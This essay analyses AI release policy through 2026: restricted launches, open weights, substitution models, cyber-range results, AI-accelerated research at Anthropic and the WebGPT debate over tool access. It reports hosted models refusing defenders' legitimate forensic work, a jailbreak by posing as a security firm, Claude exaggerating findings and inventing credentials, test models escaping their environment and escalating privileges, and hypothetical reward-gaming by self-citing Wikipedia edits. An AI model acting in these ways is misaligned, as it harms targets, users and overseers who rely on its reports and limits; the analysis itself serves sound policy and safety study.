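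Anthropic used gradual release as an argument for releasing a capability early. When it let Claude operate a computer through its screen in October 2024, it judged that its models still needed only modest safeguards. It argued that dealing with the problems then was better than first introducing the ability in a much more dangerous model. This contradicts Tegmark's list, which would withhold such permissions from the start.

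Prompt injection is a fair test of Anthropic's argument. Developers encountered the problem while agents were weak, and they have since learned a lot about defending against it. But agents became powerful before anyone had solved it. An early release helps only if developers learn faster than their models improve, and the argument doesn't cover what a company should do when developers learn more slowly.

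### Open weights and the case for holding back

A hosted service keeps the developer in control. Supporters of open weights see this as a fault as well as a protection, because the host can raise its prices, exclude some users, read what customers send and withdraw a model they depend on. Toh and Jain oppose open weights for the most capable models but still credit open weights with making research reproducible, allowing independent audits and lowering barriers for new firms. Meta made a more commercial case for its Llama models in 2024. According to Commey, it said businesses wanted to adapt models and keep sensitive data under their own control, and that running Llama 3.1 405B on their own machines cost roughly half as much as using GPT-4o.

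Restricting access may also weaken security, because many independent people maintain the software that others rely on, and a company's list of approved defenders is unlikely to include most of them. Commey accepts that these maintainers often know things about their own systems that a central team can't reproduce, but adds that extra users provide protection only when they deploy it. A 2024 US government report, which Toh and Jain cite, found that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, but recommended building the capacity to monitor them and to act as capabilities grew.

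Toh and Jain's main reply is that a developer can't vouch for a model that other people will keep changing. The developer tests one version before publishing it. People who download that version then retrain it, merge it with other models, connect it to tools and publish the results, and the original tests don't cover any of these modified versions.

One proposal would sort models into three tiers. Models for teaching could have open weights and anonymous users. Models for research and development would come with conditions, such as registration, that tightened as capability rose. Only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through a service that recorded what they did. Regulators or independent bodies would assess each model's capability, autonomy, field of use, purpose and safety record, and assign it to the strictest tier that any one of these required. A moderately capable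 model could therefore be placed in the top tier because it worked for long periods with delegated authority.

The tiered scheme preserves the developer's powers over the models it covers. It does not affect comparable weights that a company in another country has already published, and its tiers do not take them into account.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the law to hold models back when necessary. He has compared frontier models to aircraft, which must pass technical tests because a badly designed one could kill many people. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but wants to slow it enough to keep it safe. One of his proposals, reported by WPXI, would give legal force to an if-then commitment. A developer whose model exceeded a set level of capability could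 not continue to train or deploy it until safety and security had improved to match.

### The restricted releases of 2026

During 2026 the three leading American developers all withheld some of their strongest capabilities from the public. They gave different kinds of reason:

| Model | Access | Reason for the restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | Selected organisations | Strength at cyber attack, with no threshold set in advance |
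| GPT-6 Astra, September | The public, with advanced cyber functions for vetted users | OpenAI's Critical level for cyber attack |
| Gemini 4 Argon, September | A restricted group | Safety concerns |
| New Anthropic frontier models, November | No general release yet | Misuse classifiers not good enough |

OpenAI's criterion is the model's capability, while Anthropic's in November is the quality of its safeguards, so Anthropic can lift the restriction without making the model weaker. Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that Google would withhold Argon, its most powerful model, from the public "for now".

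Expense was a consideration with Mythos, as well as safety. *AI 162 Visions of Mythos* relays Anthropic's statement that the model was "very expensive" to serve and that the company wanted to make it much more efficient before any general release. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk" of a lead of several months by doing so.

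Press accounts of Amodei's November essay have confused several decisions. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*, presents a six-week delay of a public release, but the passages he quotes from the essay do not put a length on that hold. Amodei describes these measures separately:

- **A hold on general release.** Anthropic paused the release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers, which screen for dangerous requests. It had found them "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".
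- **A limit on internal use.** Anthropic delayed full use of one frontier model by its own staff and systems while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring.
- **A delay in training.** Anthropic put off pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January.

StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, reproduces the paragraph on training. Anthropic wanted the pause mainly to protect its model weights from theft and to improve the model's alignment, or how well its behaviour fits human intentions. Amodei says no incident prompted it. The pause would not by itself keep any finished model from customers. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* distinguishes the training pause from the release of models and notes that updates to the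 company's Mythos and Fable models had continued in recent months.

Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't confirm the training delay, because only Anthropic knows the original date and decides when the work is good enough. The post accepts that the schedule probably changed, since Anthropic had disclosed a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. The hold on release is easier to observe, because the public can see whether a new model appears. But outsiders can't judge whether the classifiers have met the standard unless they know the standard and can test the classifiers against it.

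A good enough classifier may also be impossible for some kinds of work. In June, after the US government ordered Fable 5 offline, the administration said Anthropic could restore the model once it had closed a way around the safeguards. Mowshowitz, in *AI #173*, thought this impossible because a model that is good at writing secure code can also recognize insecure code, so a classifier that reliably blocked attackers would block defenders too. This is a strong objection to judging requests by their content alone, but a weaker one to trusted access, where the host also knows who is asking.

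### Keeping a model inside the company

Some employees of Anthropic and OpenAI doubt that better safeguards will arrive in time. Mills (2026) drew on accounts from more than two dozen people familiar with the internal debates for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, an Axios report published on 24 November. They said that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many staff no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. OpenAI had already shelved the public release of one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

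The companies were also debating whether to reserve future frontier models for internal use. Outsiders might then benefit only through particular products, such as those for business, science or mathematics. Anonymous accounts can't establish how many employees hold these views, but they are good evidence that the dispute exists and that it concerns finished models as well as hypothetical ones.

Anthropic told Axios, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," and said that its responsibility begins in training. The summer's break-in at Hugging Face supports this, because OpenAI identified the main driver as a research model for internal use only. A company that thinks a model too dangerous to release therefore needs a separate reason to think it safe to run internally. Keeping a model internal also concentrates a powerful tool in a few companies and denies it to outside defenders.

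### Attackers, defenders and substitutes

Everyone in this debate agrees that restriction delays somebody. Commey uses a mathematical model to examine who is delayed. The model divides the people affected into skilled attackers (such as states and organised criminals), casual attackers with few resources, and a large, scattered population of defenders.

Someone who can't get a restricted model may find a substitute, meaning another model good enough for the same task. Skilled attackers can steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or wait for a rival's release. A small hospital's security staff may have few of these routes. Commey assumes that each group finds substitutes at a constant rate λ, so that somebody who has already waited a year is no more likely to find one tomorrow than somebody who began today. The chance of still having no substitute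 after *t* years is then

e^(−λt)

Immediate release gives the model to everyone. At time *t*, it has added capability only for those who would otherwise still be waiting, so if *q* is how useful the model is to a group, the average gain from release is

*q* × e^(−λt)

Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for skilled attackers and 0.70 for defenders, which correspond to average waits of about 13 and 17 months. Suppose the model is equally useful to all three groups, and casual attackers have no route to a substitute. The formula then gives the share of the full capability that release adds:

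| Time since the decision | Skilled attackers | Defenders | Casual attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 62% | 70% | Nearly 100% |
| 1 year | 39% | 50% | Nearly 100% |
| 2 years | 15% | 25% | Nearly 100% |

After a year of restriction, 61% of skilled attackers would have found a substitute, compared with half of the defenders. Restriction therefore leaves a larger share of defenders than of skilled attackers without one, even though it is supposed to give defenders time. Release does more for defenders than for skilled attackers.

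The result depends on which group finds substitutes faster. In one of Commey's counterexamples, attackers find them at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at 1.5, and after a year release adds 82% for attackers and 22% for defenders. The result also depends on how useful the model is to each group. At the original rates, skilled attackers would gain more than defenders after a year if the model were at least 29% more useful to them than to defenders. In Commey's baseline it is about 16% more useful to attackers, so defenders still gain more, but by a smaller margin.

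### Why casual attackers decide the ranking

Commey weighs the value of the defenders' gain against the harm from both groups of attackers, plus a penalty because nobody can recall published weights. Release can therefore be the worse choice even when the defenders' gain is larger.

Suppose that one unit of capability prevents as much harm when defenders have it as it causes when skilled attackers have it. After a year, release gives defenders 0.50 units and skilled attackers 0.39, a net benefit of 0.11. Casual attackers gain a whole unit. If that unit does 11% as much harm as it would in skilled attackers' hands, the benefit disappears, even before allowing for the fact that released weights can't be recalled. If each unit prevents twice as much harm in defenders' hands, the break-even point rises to 61%. A reader who accepts all of Commey's rates could therefore still favour or oppose release,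 depending on how much damage they expect unskilled people to do with the model.

His full calculation compares four policies, adding benefits such as privacy and competition, and letting a wide gap between attack and defence do disproportionate harm. With the baseline inputs they rank as follows, where a score nearer zero is better:

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Early access for selected defenders, then open weights with safeguards | −1.067 |
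| Open weights with safeguards at once | −1.112 |
| Controlled access | −1.459 |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 |

The inputs are assumptions, so this ranking is not evidence for any of the policies. Commey varied thirteen inputs over 2,048 combinations, and each policy ranked best in at least one. Controlled access ranked best in 2.5% of combinations in the quarter with the least casual misuse and 38.2% in the quarter with the most. How quickly skilled attackers found substitutes mattered less, with the share falling from 25.3% in the slowest quarter to 12.9% in the fastest. Varying the general benefits of release moved the share from 31.5% to 6.5%. These percentages describe the combinations Commey chose and are not probabilities. When he widened the input ranges, controlled access's overall share rose from 18.3% to 32.3%.

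Safeguards in open weights do well in Commey's calculation even though skilled attackers can remove them. Commey assumes that they deter 62% of casual misuse and reduce the model's usefulness to defenders by 13%. The 62% may be too high, because once one skilled person has removed a model's refusals and published the result, a casual attacker only has to download it. Toh and Jain make this point about descendants. The deterrence therefore depends on how hard it is to find an altered copy.

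### How long a restriction lasts

Commey assumes that casual attackers have almost no substitutes. That can't remain true for long if companies keep publishing capable open weights. Commey reports that in July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute found that the leading open-weight models performed about as well at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. In the institute's tests between January and September 2025, the lag was six to ten months.

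Price is unlikely to stop many people. The institute estimated that one long attempt on a cyber range, using 100 million tokens, would cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with the open-weight GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. These figures use advertised prices and leave out the attacker's labour and the work of getting into a real target. The evidence for longer attacks also comes from only a handful of ranges.

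A lag of five and a half months, the middle of the institute's range, would correspond to a rate of about 2.2 a year in Commey's formula, more than twice his figure for skilled attackers. At that rate, releasing the model after a year would add only about 11% of the full capability for anyone able to use the open-weight substitute, which could include many casual attackers and many defenders. The comparison is rough because, as Commey warns, the lag between release dates differs from the time a particular group needs to put a substitute to use. Still, it suggests that withholding a model such as Mythos delays access to its capabilities by months rather than years.

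A restriction can be worthwhile even if it delays harm by only a few months. If the earlier estimate of $67.9 billion a year in added harm were right, each month of delay would avoid about $5.7 billion, though the estimate is too uncertain to give much confidence in that figure.

Being able to download a model also does not mean being able to use it. The Chinese company Moonshot AI published the weights of its Kimi K3 model on 27 July 2026, eleven days after opening hosted access. It recommends running them on at least 64 specialised processors, which a small hospital will not have. Commey shows that delays in putting a model to use matter. If defenders and skilled attackers receive the weights on the same day, immediate release with safeguards is better than giving defenders early access only if the defenders start using the model first. A well-funded attacker may well start using it before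 a small hospital does.

How far Chinese companies lag behind American ones may itself depend on what American companies release. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* argues that Chinese developers keep up partly by training on American models' answers and copying methods that have already worked. It estimates that Chinese companies are six to seven months behind, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't do this. If American companies held each model for another six months before release, Chinese developers would have to wait roughly six months longer to learn from it.

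This is a serious objection to Commey's assumption that the rates stay constant when a developer restricts its model. If ChinaTalk is right, restriction both denies attackers immediate access and lengthens their wait for the capability. It would also delay defenders who rely on Chinese open weights, so the argument strengthens the case that withholding works but does not show that it favours defenders. Other developers would still follow the leading ones to some extent, through espionage, published research and employees who talk.

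### What attackers have done with hosted models

Reports of misuse give some idea of which attackers a host can keep out. In November 2025 Anthropic described a campaign by a group it called GTG-1002, which it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code against about thirty organisations and broken into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. The attackers got past its refusals by posing as employees of a security firm doing defensive tests. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings and invented credentials, which hindered the attackers.

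The case supports both sides. The attackers were skilled and used an ordinary hosted product without having to wait for a substitute, so public access with refusals had not delayed them much. But Anthropic could see the activity, investigate it and ban the accounts, which would have been impossible if they had been running downloaded weights. A trusted-access scheme would at least have made the attackers prove that the security firm existed.

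By September 2026 Anthropic was more worried about unskilled people. WDBO's *Anthropic says it blocked misuse of its AI* reports the company's statement that elaborate cyber attacks no longer require sophisticated skills, and that lone individuals can create threats that would have been impossible a year earlier. If so, a unit of capability does a good deal of harm in the hands of casual attackers, which favours restriction in Commey's calculation. The statement comes from a company that sells hosted access and can count only the misuse it detects on its own service. Nobody has a comparable record for open weights, because publishers can't observe how others use them. Misuse reports therefore can't establish which form of release leads to more harm.

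### What defenders have done with access

Restrictions on AI models can hamper defenders, as they did at Hugging Face after the break-in of July 2026. Its staff wanted AI agents to help them reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. They first tried leading commercial models, which refused requests that contained the attacker's real commands and programs. The staff finished the work with GLM-5.2 on their own machines, which also kept the evidence inside the company.

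Commey calls this a single incident without a controlled comparison, and nobody has measured how often hosted models refuse defenders' requests. Hugging Face recommended that hosts keep their safeguards and that defenders have a vetted model ready on their own machines for work a hosted model refuses. Commey suggests an emergency mode in which a host gives identified responders wider access for one case, with secure logs and a review afterwards. Either approach would help defenders in an incident like this one without requiring the developer to publish its newest model.

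Early access for selected defenders, as with Mythos, is supposed to put them ahead before everyone else has the model. In Commey's model, it succeeds if a defender has protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the public release. If defenders deploy at rate μ, attackers find substitutes at rate λ and the early-access period lasts τ years, the chance of success is

μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

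Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5 a year, an average of about five months to deploy. The formula then gives these chances, with his rate for skilled attackers and with the faster one suggested by the lag of open-weight models:

| Length of early access | Attackers' rate 0.95 | Attackers' rate 2.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 32% | 29% |
| 6 months | 60% | 48% |
| 1 year | 70% | 53% |
| No limit | 72% | 53% |

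Mythos Preview was announced in April, and Amodei gave a June date for the end of the hold, a period of roughly two months. On these figures, most defenders would not have finished in that time. Extending the hold much beyond a year achieves almost nothing, because by then either attackers have found a substitute or defenders have finished. Helping defenders deploy faster does more. If they took two and a half months on average instead of five, the chance of success within two months would rise from 32% to about 52%, assuming the slower rate for attackers.

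The number of flaws that defenders find with early access is a poor measure of its success, because a flaw stays dangerous until the people who run the software install the repair. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI and passes them to the defenders of government systems and critical infrastructure, and said that the work had begun. According to Commey, the announcement gave no figures for how quickly anyone repaired the flaws. He recommends tying the end of early access to results such as tested patches and protected systems rather than to a date. A developer following that advice would have to agree beforehand with its chosen defenders on what results were enough, and decide what to do if a rival published the weights of a comparable model before the defenders had finished.

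## Does the ability to write code raise the risk?

Fixing a security flaw and exploiting it both begin with reading a program and working out what it does. A model that helps defenders do this could also help attackers, which is one reason to think that code writing makes a model dangerous. Tegmark's rule against teaching AI to code was based on a different concern, that such a model would help people build stronger models. Researchers can watch a model attack a test network, but their evidence on whether code writing speeds up AI research comes mostly from one company's private records.

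### What OpenAI expected in 2021

OpenAI made Codex by training GPT models further on public code. In *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021) gave it 164 short programming problems and ran its answers to see whether they worked. Codex solved 28.8% of the problems on the first try, while GPT-3 solved none.

The paper included a hazard analysis, a systematic search for ways the product could cause harm. OpenAI's researchers concluded that Codex did not make malware materially easier to write. It could write parts of a malicious program, but it was worse than simple scanning tools at finding security flaws. They expected more powerful models to change this, and by September 2026 Anthropic was reporting that elaborate cyber attacks no longer required sophisticated skills.

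They also warned that programmers would rely too heavily on what the model wrote. Most of the paid testers in Anthropic's experiment failed to refuse a clearly dangerous command, which suggests they were right about this too. They thought productivity gains might be limited because engineers spend only part of the day writing code. That is still the main reason to doubt that eight times as much code means eight times as much research.

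Codex could write working functions but was still a poor attacker, so being able to write code was evidently not enough. An attack also requires trying several approaches, recovering from failures and keeping track of what has worked over many hours.

### From writing code to attacking a network

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests this longer kind of work on The Last Ones, the 32-step cyber range that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 both completed. The simulated network has about 20 machines in four sections, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours for the attack. The model starts with access to the network and has to steal data from a protected internal database. Along the way, it must map the network, steal passwords, exploit flaws, move from machine to machine and work out what unfamiliar programs do.

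According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the 32 steps form nine milestones. The model uses a standard security-testing toolkit, and software condenses the record of its earlier work so that a long run can continue.

| Model | Tokens per run | Average steps out of 32 | Full completions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
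| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 100 million | – | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 22 | 2 or 3 of 10 |

AISI's paper on the range (Folkerts et al., 2026) reports the figures for 10 million tokens. Part of the improvement in the table comes from larger token budgets, since Opus 4.6 got much further with ten times as many tokens. But at the same budget, Opus 4.6 completed nearly six times as many steps as GPT-4o, a model about eighteen months older.

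AISI first reported three completions for Mythos Preview, and The Decoder explains that the later figure of six came from a newer version, which Anthropic also gave to its partners. Two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about 37% of the time by chance, so the increase is weak evidence of improvement. Sources disagree about the number of completions for GPT-5.5. OpenAI's system card gives two, and MindStudio's *Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 Pass the 'Last Ones' Cyberattack Benchmark* attributes the same figure to AISI, but *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* reports three. The disagreement hardly matters, because chance could easily produce a difference of one completion in ten runs.

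The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, a simulated industrial control system called Cooling Tower, in three of ten attempts. No earlier model had done so.

These results don't show how much coding skill contributed. Between GPT-4o and Mythos Preview, models also became better at reasoning, planning and using tools, and any of these would help an attacker. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, gives reasons to think that code matters a lot. Models train heavily on code, and developers can check it more easily than most other work, so coding ability improves quickly with training. A cyber attack also takes place entirely on computers, where a model can act directly. By contrast, someone making a nuclear weapon still needs enriched uranium and specialised facilities, however well the model programs.

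### What a range without defenders cannot show

AISI's ranges have no staff watching the network, no defensive software and no penalty for setting off an alarm. A model can therefore make as much noise as it likes. Suppose that each of the 32 steps carried a 5% chance that somebody would notice the intruder and shut it out. The chance of getting through all of them unnoticed would be

0.95³² ≈ 0.19

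and a model that completes the undefended range 60% of the time would succeed about 12% of the time. With a 1% chance of detection per step, it would succeed about 43% of the time. Nobody knows which figure is closer for a given company, and a careful attacker might take fewer risks than a model that has no reason to hide.

The designers also planted the flaws so that there was a route to the database, and a real network may not have one. The model starts inside the network, so the range doesn't test whether it can break in.

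The break-in at Hugging Face is strong evidence that models can hack systems outside prepared test ranges. According to OpenAI's preliminary account, summarised by CSIS, its models exploited a previously unknown flaw to leave their test environment, gave themselves wider privileges and moved between systems. Nobody had laid out that route for them. One incident can't establish a success rate, since we don't know how many similar attempts failed.

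### Finding and repairing flaws

The same skill has also helped defenders. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), automated systems found 18 previously unknown flaws in real software and produced 11 patches, according to CSIS. The finalists also found 54 planted flaws and repaired 43 of them, according to DARPA. Google DeepMind reported in October 2025 that its CodeMender agent had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects in six months.

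In both of DARPA's counts, the systems found more flaws than they repaired. A repair has to remove the flaw without breaking anything else, while an attacker may need only one exploitable flaw. But defenders can usually read all the source code, and they can search it for flaws before they publish the program.

CSIS concludes that policymakers should avoid restricting these models too tightly and make sure defenders can use them before attackers do. The counts show that defenders would lose something valuable if models could not write code. They don't show that defenders gain more than attackers, because nobody has counted the attacks these repairs prevented.

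### More code and faster research

Tegmark's argument about self-improvement depends on a chain of effects. Models write code for AI researchers, the researchers get more done, this leads to better models, and those models write better code. The evidence is strongest for the first link and weakens after that.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, compared with a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2024 that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code, and the following April that the share was well over 30%. These shares don't measure how fast engineers work, because an engineer whose model writes nearly all the code still has to decide what to build and review the result.

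Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. The company calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because counting lines measures quantity and not quality.

In July METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, estimated what the eightfold increase would imply for research. One of its calculations uses a Cobb–Douglas function, a standard formula in economics for combining two inputs:

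output = *C*^β × *W*^(1−β)

Here *C* is the amount of code, *W* is the amount of other work and β is the share of time researchers spent coding before they had AI. If β is one half and other work stays the same, eight times as much code multiplies output by √8, or about 2.8. METR found that all the models of output it tried gave a gain of more than two. But these estimates depend on each line of code being as good and concise as before. If half of the new lines were padding, the amount of useful code would only quadruple, and output would only double.

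The formula also assumes that researchers can make good use of extra code. If every result instead needed a fixed amount of code, a researcher who used to spend half the day coding could at most double her output, even if coding took no time. She would then need only twice as much code. So an eightfold increase in code suggests that people are writing many programs they would once have done without, some of which are probably not worth much.

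METR (2026) made a similar point in a May survey of AI use. Workers may take on extra tasks because AI does them quickly, so measures of speed probably exaggerate the value of what they produce. Experiments on programmers can instead understate the benefit of AI. In a follow-up to its software development trial, METR (2026) found that 30% to 50% of developers held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. This excluded some of the work on which AI helps most, so METR thought its estimate was probably too low.

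People's opinions of their own productivity are even harder to interpret. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, explains that an earlier claim of a fourfold gain, read straightforwardly, would mean the AI was as useful to Anthropic as having every technical employee do four hours' work in one, including meetings and thinking. Redwood considered that very unlikely. By October 2026, Anthropic staff in informal polls estimated the gain from their best internal model at around twelvefold. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because staff gave them with little thought and because speeding up individual employees does not speed up the whole company by the same amount.

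### How fast Anthropic's models are improving

The best evidence on the rest of the chain is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). From 12 August to 29 October, METR examined Anthropic's internal test scores, computing use and staffing, and interviewed about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free use of the models for the work.

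METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main measurement used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one scale. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had gained points on that scale 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

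| Measure at Anthropic | Multiple of the earlier level |
|---|---|
| Staff estimates of their own productivity, October 2026 | About 12 |
| Code merged per engineer per day, spring 2026 | 8 |
| Research output per person, inferred from the code | More than 2 |
| Rate at which models gain points on the index | 1.9 |

Although the rows cover different periods, code output and personal productivity have grown much more than the pace of model improvement. One likely reason is that research also needs computing power for experiments, and programming faster doesn't give researchers more of it.

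The figure of 1.9 is less certain than its interval suggests. Bot Mutiny reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the data give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gives 1.4. METR suggests that the gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its models' abilities, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than others. The index also covers tasks that are easy to check, so it may overstate improvement on messier work. Progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow.

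METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the causes simply add together, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of twice as fast. METR thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of an earlier acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

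Even the 80% covers every use of AI in research, including writing code, analysing data and suggesting experiments. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, so readers cannot see most of what would help them judge the figure. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, told critics that revealing the causes of the speed-up would be commercially sensitive and would risk "handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The explanation is reasonable, but it leaves the public relying on METR's judgement.

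Much of the acceleration involves models that Anthropic has not released. The estimate was 1.7 without the newest models and 1.9 with them. Keeping a strong coding model from the public therefore prevents criminals from using it but does not stop it from speeding up AI research inside the company.

This also makes Anthropic's threshold for AI research hard to apply. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

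### Whether the improvement sustains itself

A faster pace does not by itself mean that an intelligence explosion has begun. Suppose that researchers make a model 10% better, and that its help leads to a further 6% improvement, which leads to another 3.6%, and so on. Each gain is 60% of the last, so the total approaches

10% ÷ (1 − 0.6) = 25%

and the process dies out unless people keep adding improvements of their own. If each gain were larger than the one before, improvement would feed itself and keep accelerating. Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops were not yet strong enough to sustain themselves. METR's later finding is compatible with this, since a loop that always dies out can still make progress much faster while people go on contributing.

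Anthropic's staff told METR that AI still speeds up research mainly by assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part. METR saw no serious shortage of computing power, data or new ideas that would prevent further progress over the next 12 months. But its understanding of these limits changed several times during the review, and it is not confident in that conclusion.

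Mowshowitz is more alarmed in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where he says full self-improvement could be less than a year away, by what he calls a naive extrapolation. He also points out that METR's public case may be weaker than its private one because the redactions removed so much evidence. That is possible, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. A trend based on one year and one company is not enough to predict when people will become unnecessary.

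Even a loop that never sustains itself would affect release decisions. If a developer leaves a safety buffer equal to six months of progress and the pace then doubles, the buffer lasts only three months. Testers and defenders would also get less done before the next model arrives, unless they speed up too.

### Could developers withhold code ability?

GPT-3's score of zero on the Codex problems shows that a model can write fluent prose but barely program. But GPT-3 also reasoned much less well than current models, so it is weak evidence of what a modern assistant would lose if developers left code out of its training.

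*To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) measured what small models lose when code is left out of their training data. It compared models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, trained on different mixtures of text and code. Relative to training on text alone, adding code raised scores for reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and for world knowledge by up to 4.2%, and it raised programming performance twelvefold. Leaving code out therefore removed most of the programming ability but only modestly reduced reasoning and knowledge.

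Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024) found more mixed results in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* Training on a larger share of code helped with mathematics and with tasks that require structured answers, but could harm performance on grammar and world knowledge. How much a model loses when code is left out of its training therefore depends on what the model is for.

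Leaving code out of training would probably weaken the strongest models more. Developers now train models to reason by giving them problems whose answers a computer can check, and programming provides a huge supply of these. Neither study tested that kind of training. A company that gave up code would also lose the model's help with its research.

Developers might try to remove only the dangerous part of a model's knowledge. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, tried this on a trained model with 7 billion parameters. Its score on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks fell from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 58.1% to 57.1%.

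Answering questions about attacks is different from carrying one out, so this trade-off may be less favorable than it looks. A model that can no longer name attack techniques may still be able to read a program, identify unusual inputs it might mishandle and write code to test them. Programmers use the same skills to repair software, so removing them would make the model worse at programming. If the weights are open, users could also restore the missing ability with further training, much as OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to produce Codex.

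A model that tutors history students or translates medical leaflets would probably be almost as useful if it couldn't write code. The developer of a general assistant is much more likely to succeed in limiting which code the model may run, and for whom, than in keeping it from learning to program.

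## Does connection to the internet and to tools raise the risk?

A developer that limits which code a model may run also has to decide what that code can connect to. Access to the internet and to tools could make the model better at something harmful, or let its own misbehaviour affect outsiders. The evidence for the second risk is stronger, because in the summer of 2026 several models attacked real organisations during tests of their hacking skills.

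### The argument over WebGPT

OpenAI faced this decision in 2021 with WebGPT, its version of GPT-3 that answered questions by searching the web. *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021) reports that the model had live access to the web during and after training. On the web, it could only send queries to the Bing search engine and follow existing links.

The WebGPT paper describes a possible danger of letting its model fill in web forms. The model had to support its answers with references, so it might add a passage to Wikipedia and then cite it. Training reinforced whatever behaviour people rated highly, so if the model did this once by chance, it would probably learn to repeat it, even though nobody had taught it to.

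Nakano and colleagues thought the risk "very low" for WebGPT, since it had no access to web forms and seemed far too weak to gain it. They argued that the more capable a model is, the more proof of safety a developer should need before giving it web access, even in training. They also suggested tripwire tests, which could detect early if a model is exploiting its access.

Critics on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, objected more to the direction of the work than to WebGPT itself. One accepted that GPT-3 was too weak to be risky online, but thought that reinforcement learning on the live internet was about the worst path AI research could take. The critic argued that it rewards a model for acting where many effects are permanent and supervision is hard, and that publishing the work would encourage others to copy it. Another commenter observed that following a link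 can delete files or ban users on many websites, even though by convention opening a page has no side effects.

Another comment raised the problem that each developer judges whether its own model is weak enough to connect, so the developer that most underestimates the danger is the most likely to go ahead.

Hilton argues in *Truthful LMs as a warm-up for aligned AGI* that the stronger a model becomes, the less access it needs to cause harm, so a restriction on access must be severe to make much difference. He found it hard to justify a severe restriction because it would hinder research. He also sees a benefit in connecting weak models, because problems appear while little is at stake and organisations get practice in assessing them. But he thinks developers should be careful before training a model on tasks that require it to change something in the real world.

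The main critic replied to Hilton that even partial isolation helps, for instance by making it harder for a model to learn to manipulate people. Experiments meant to teach early lessons would also need strong safeguards and a clear stopping point.

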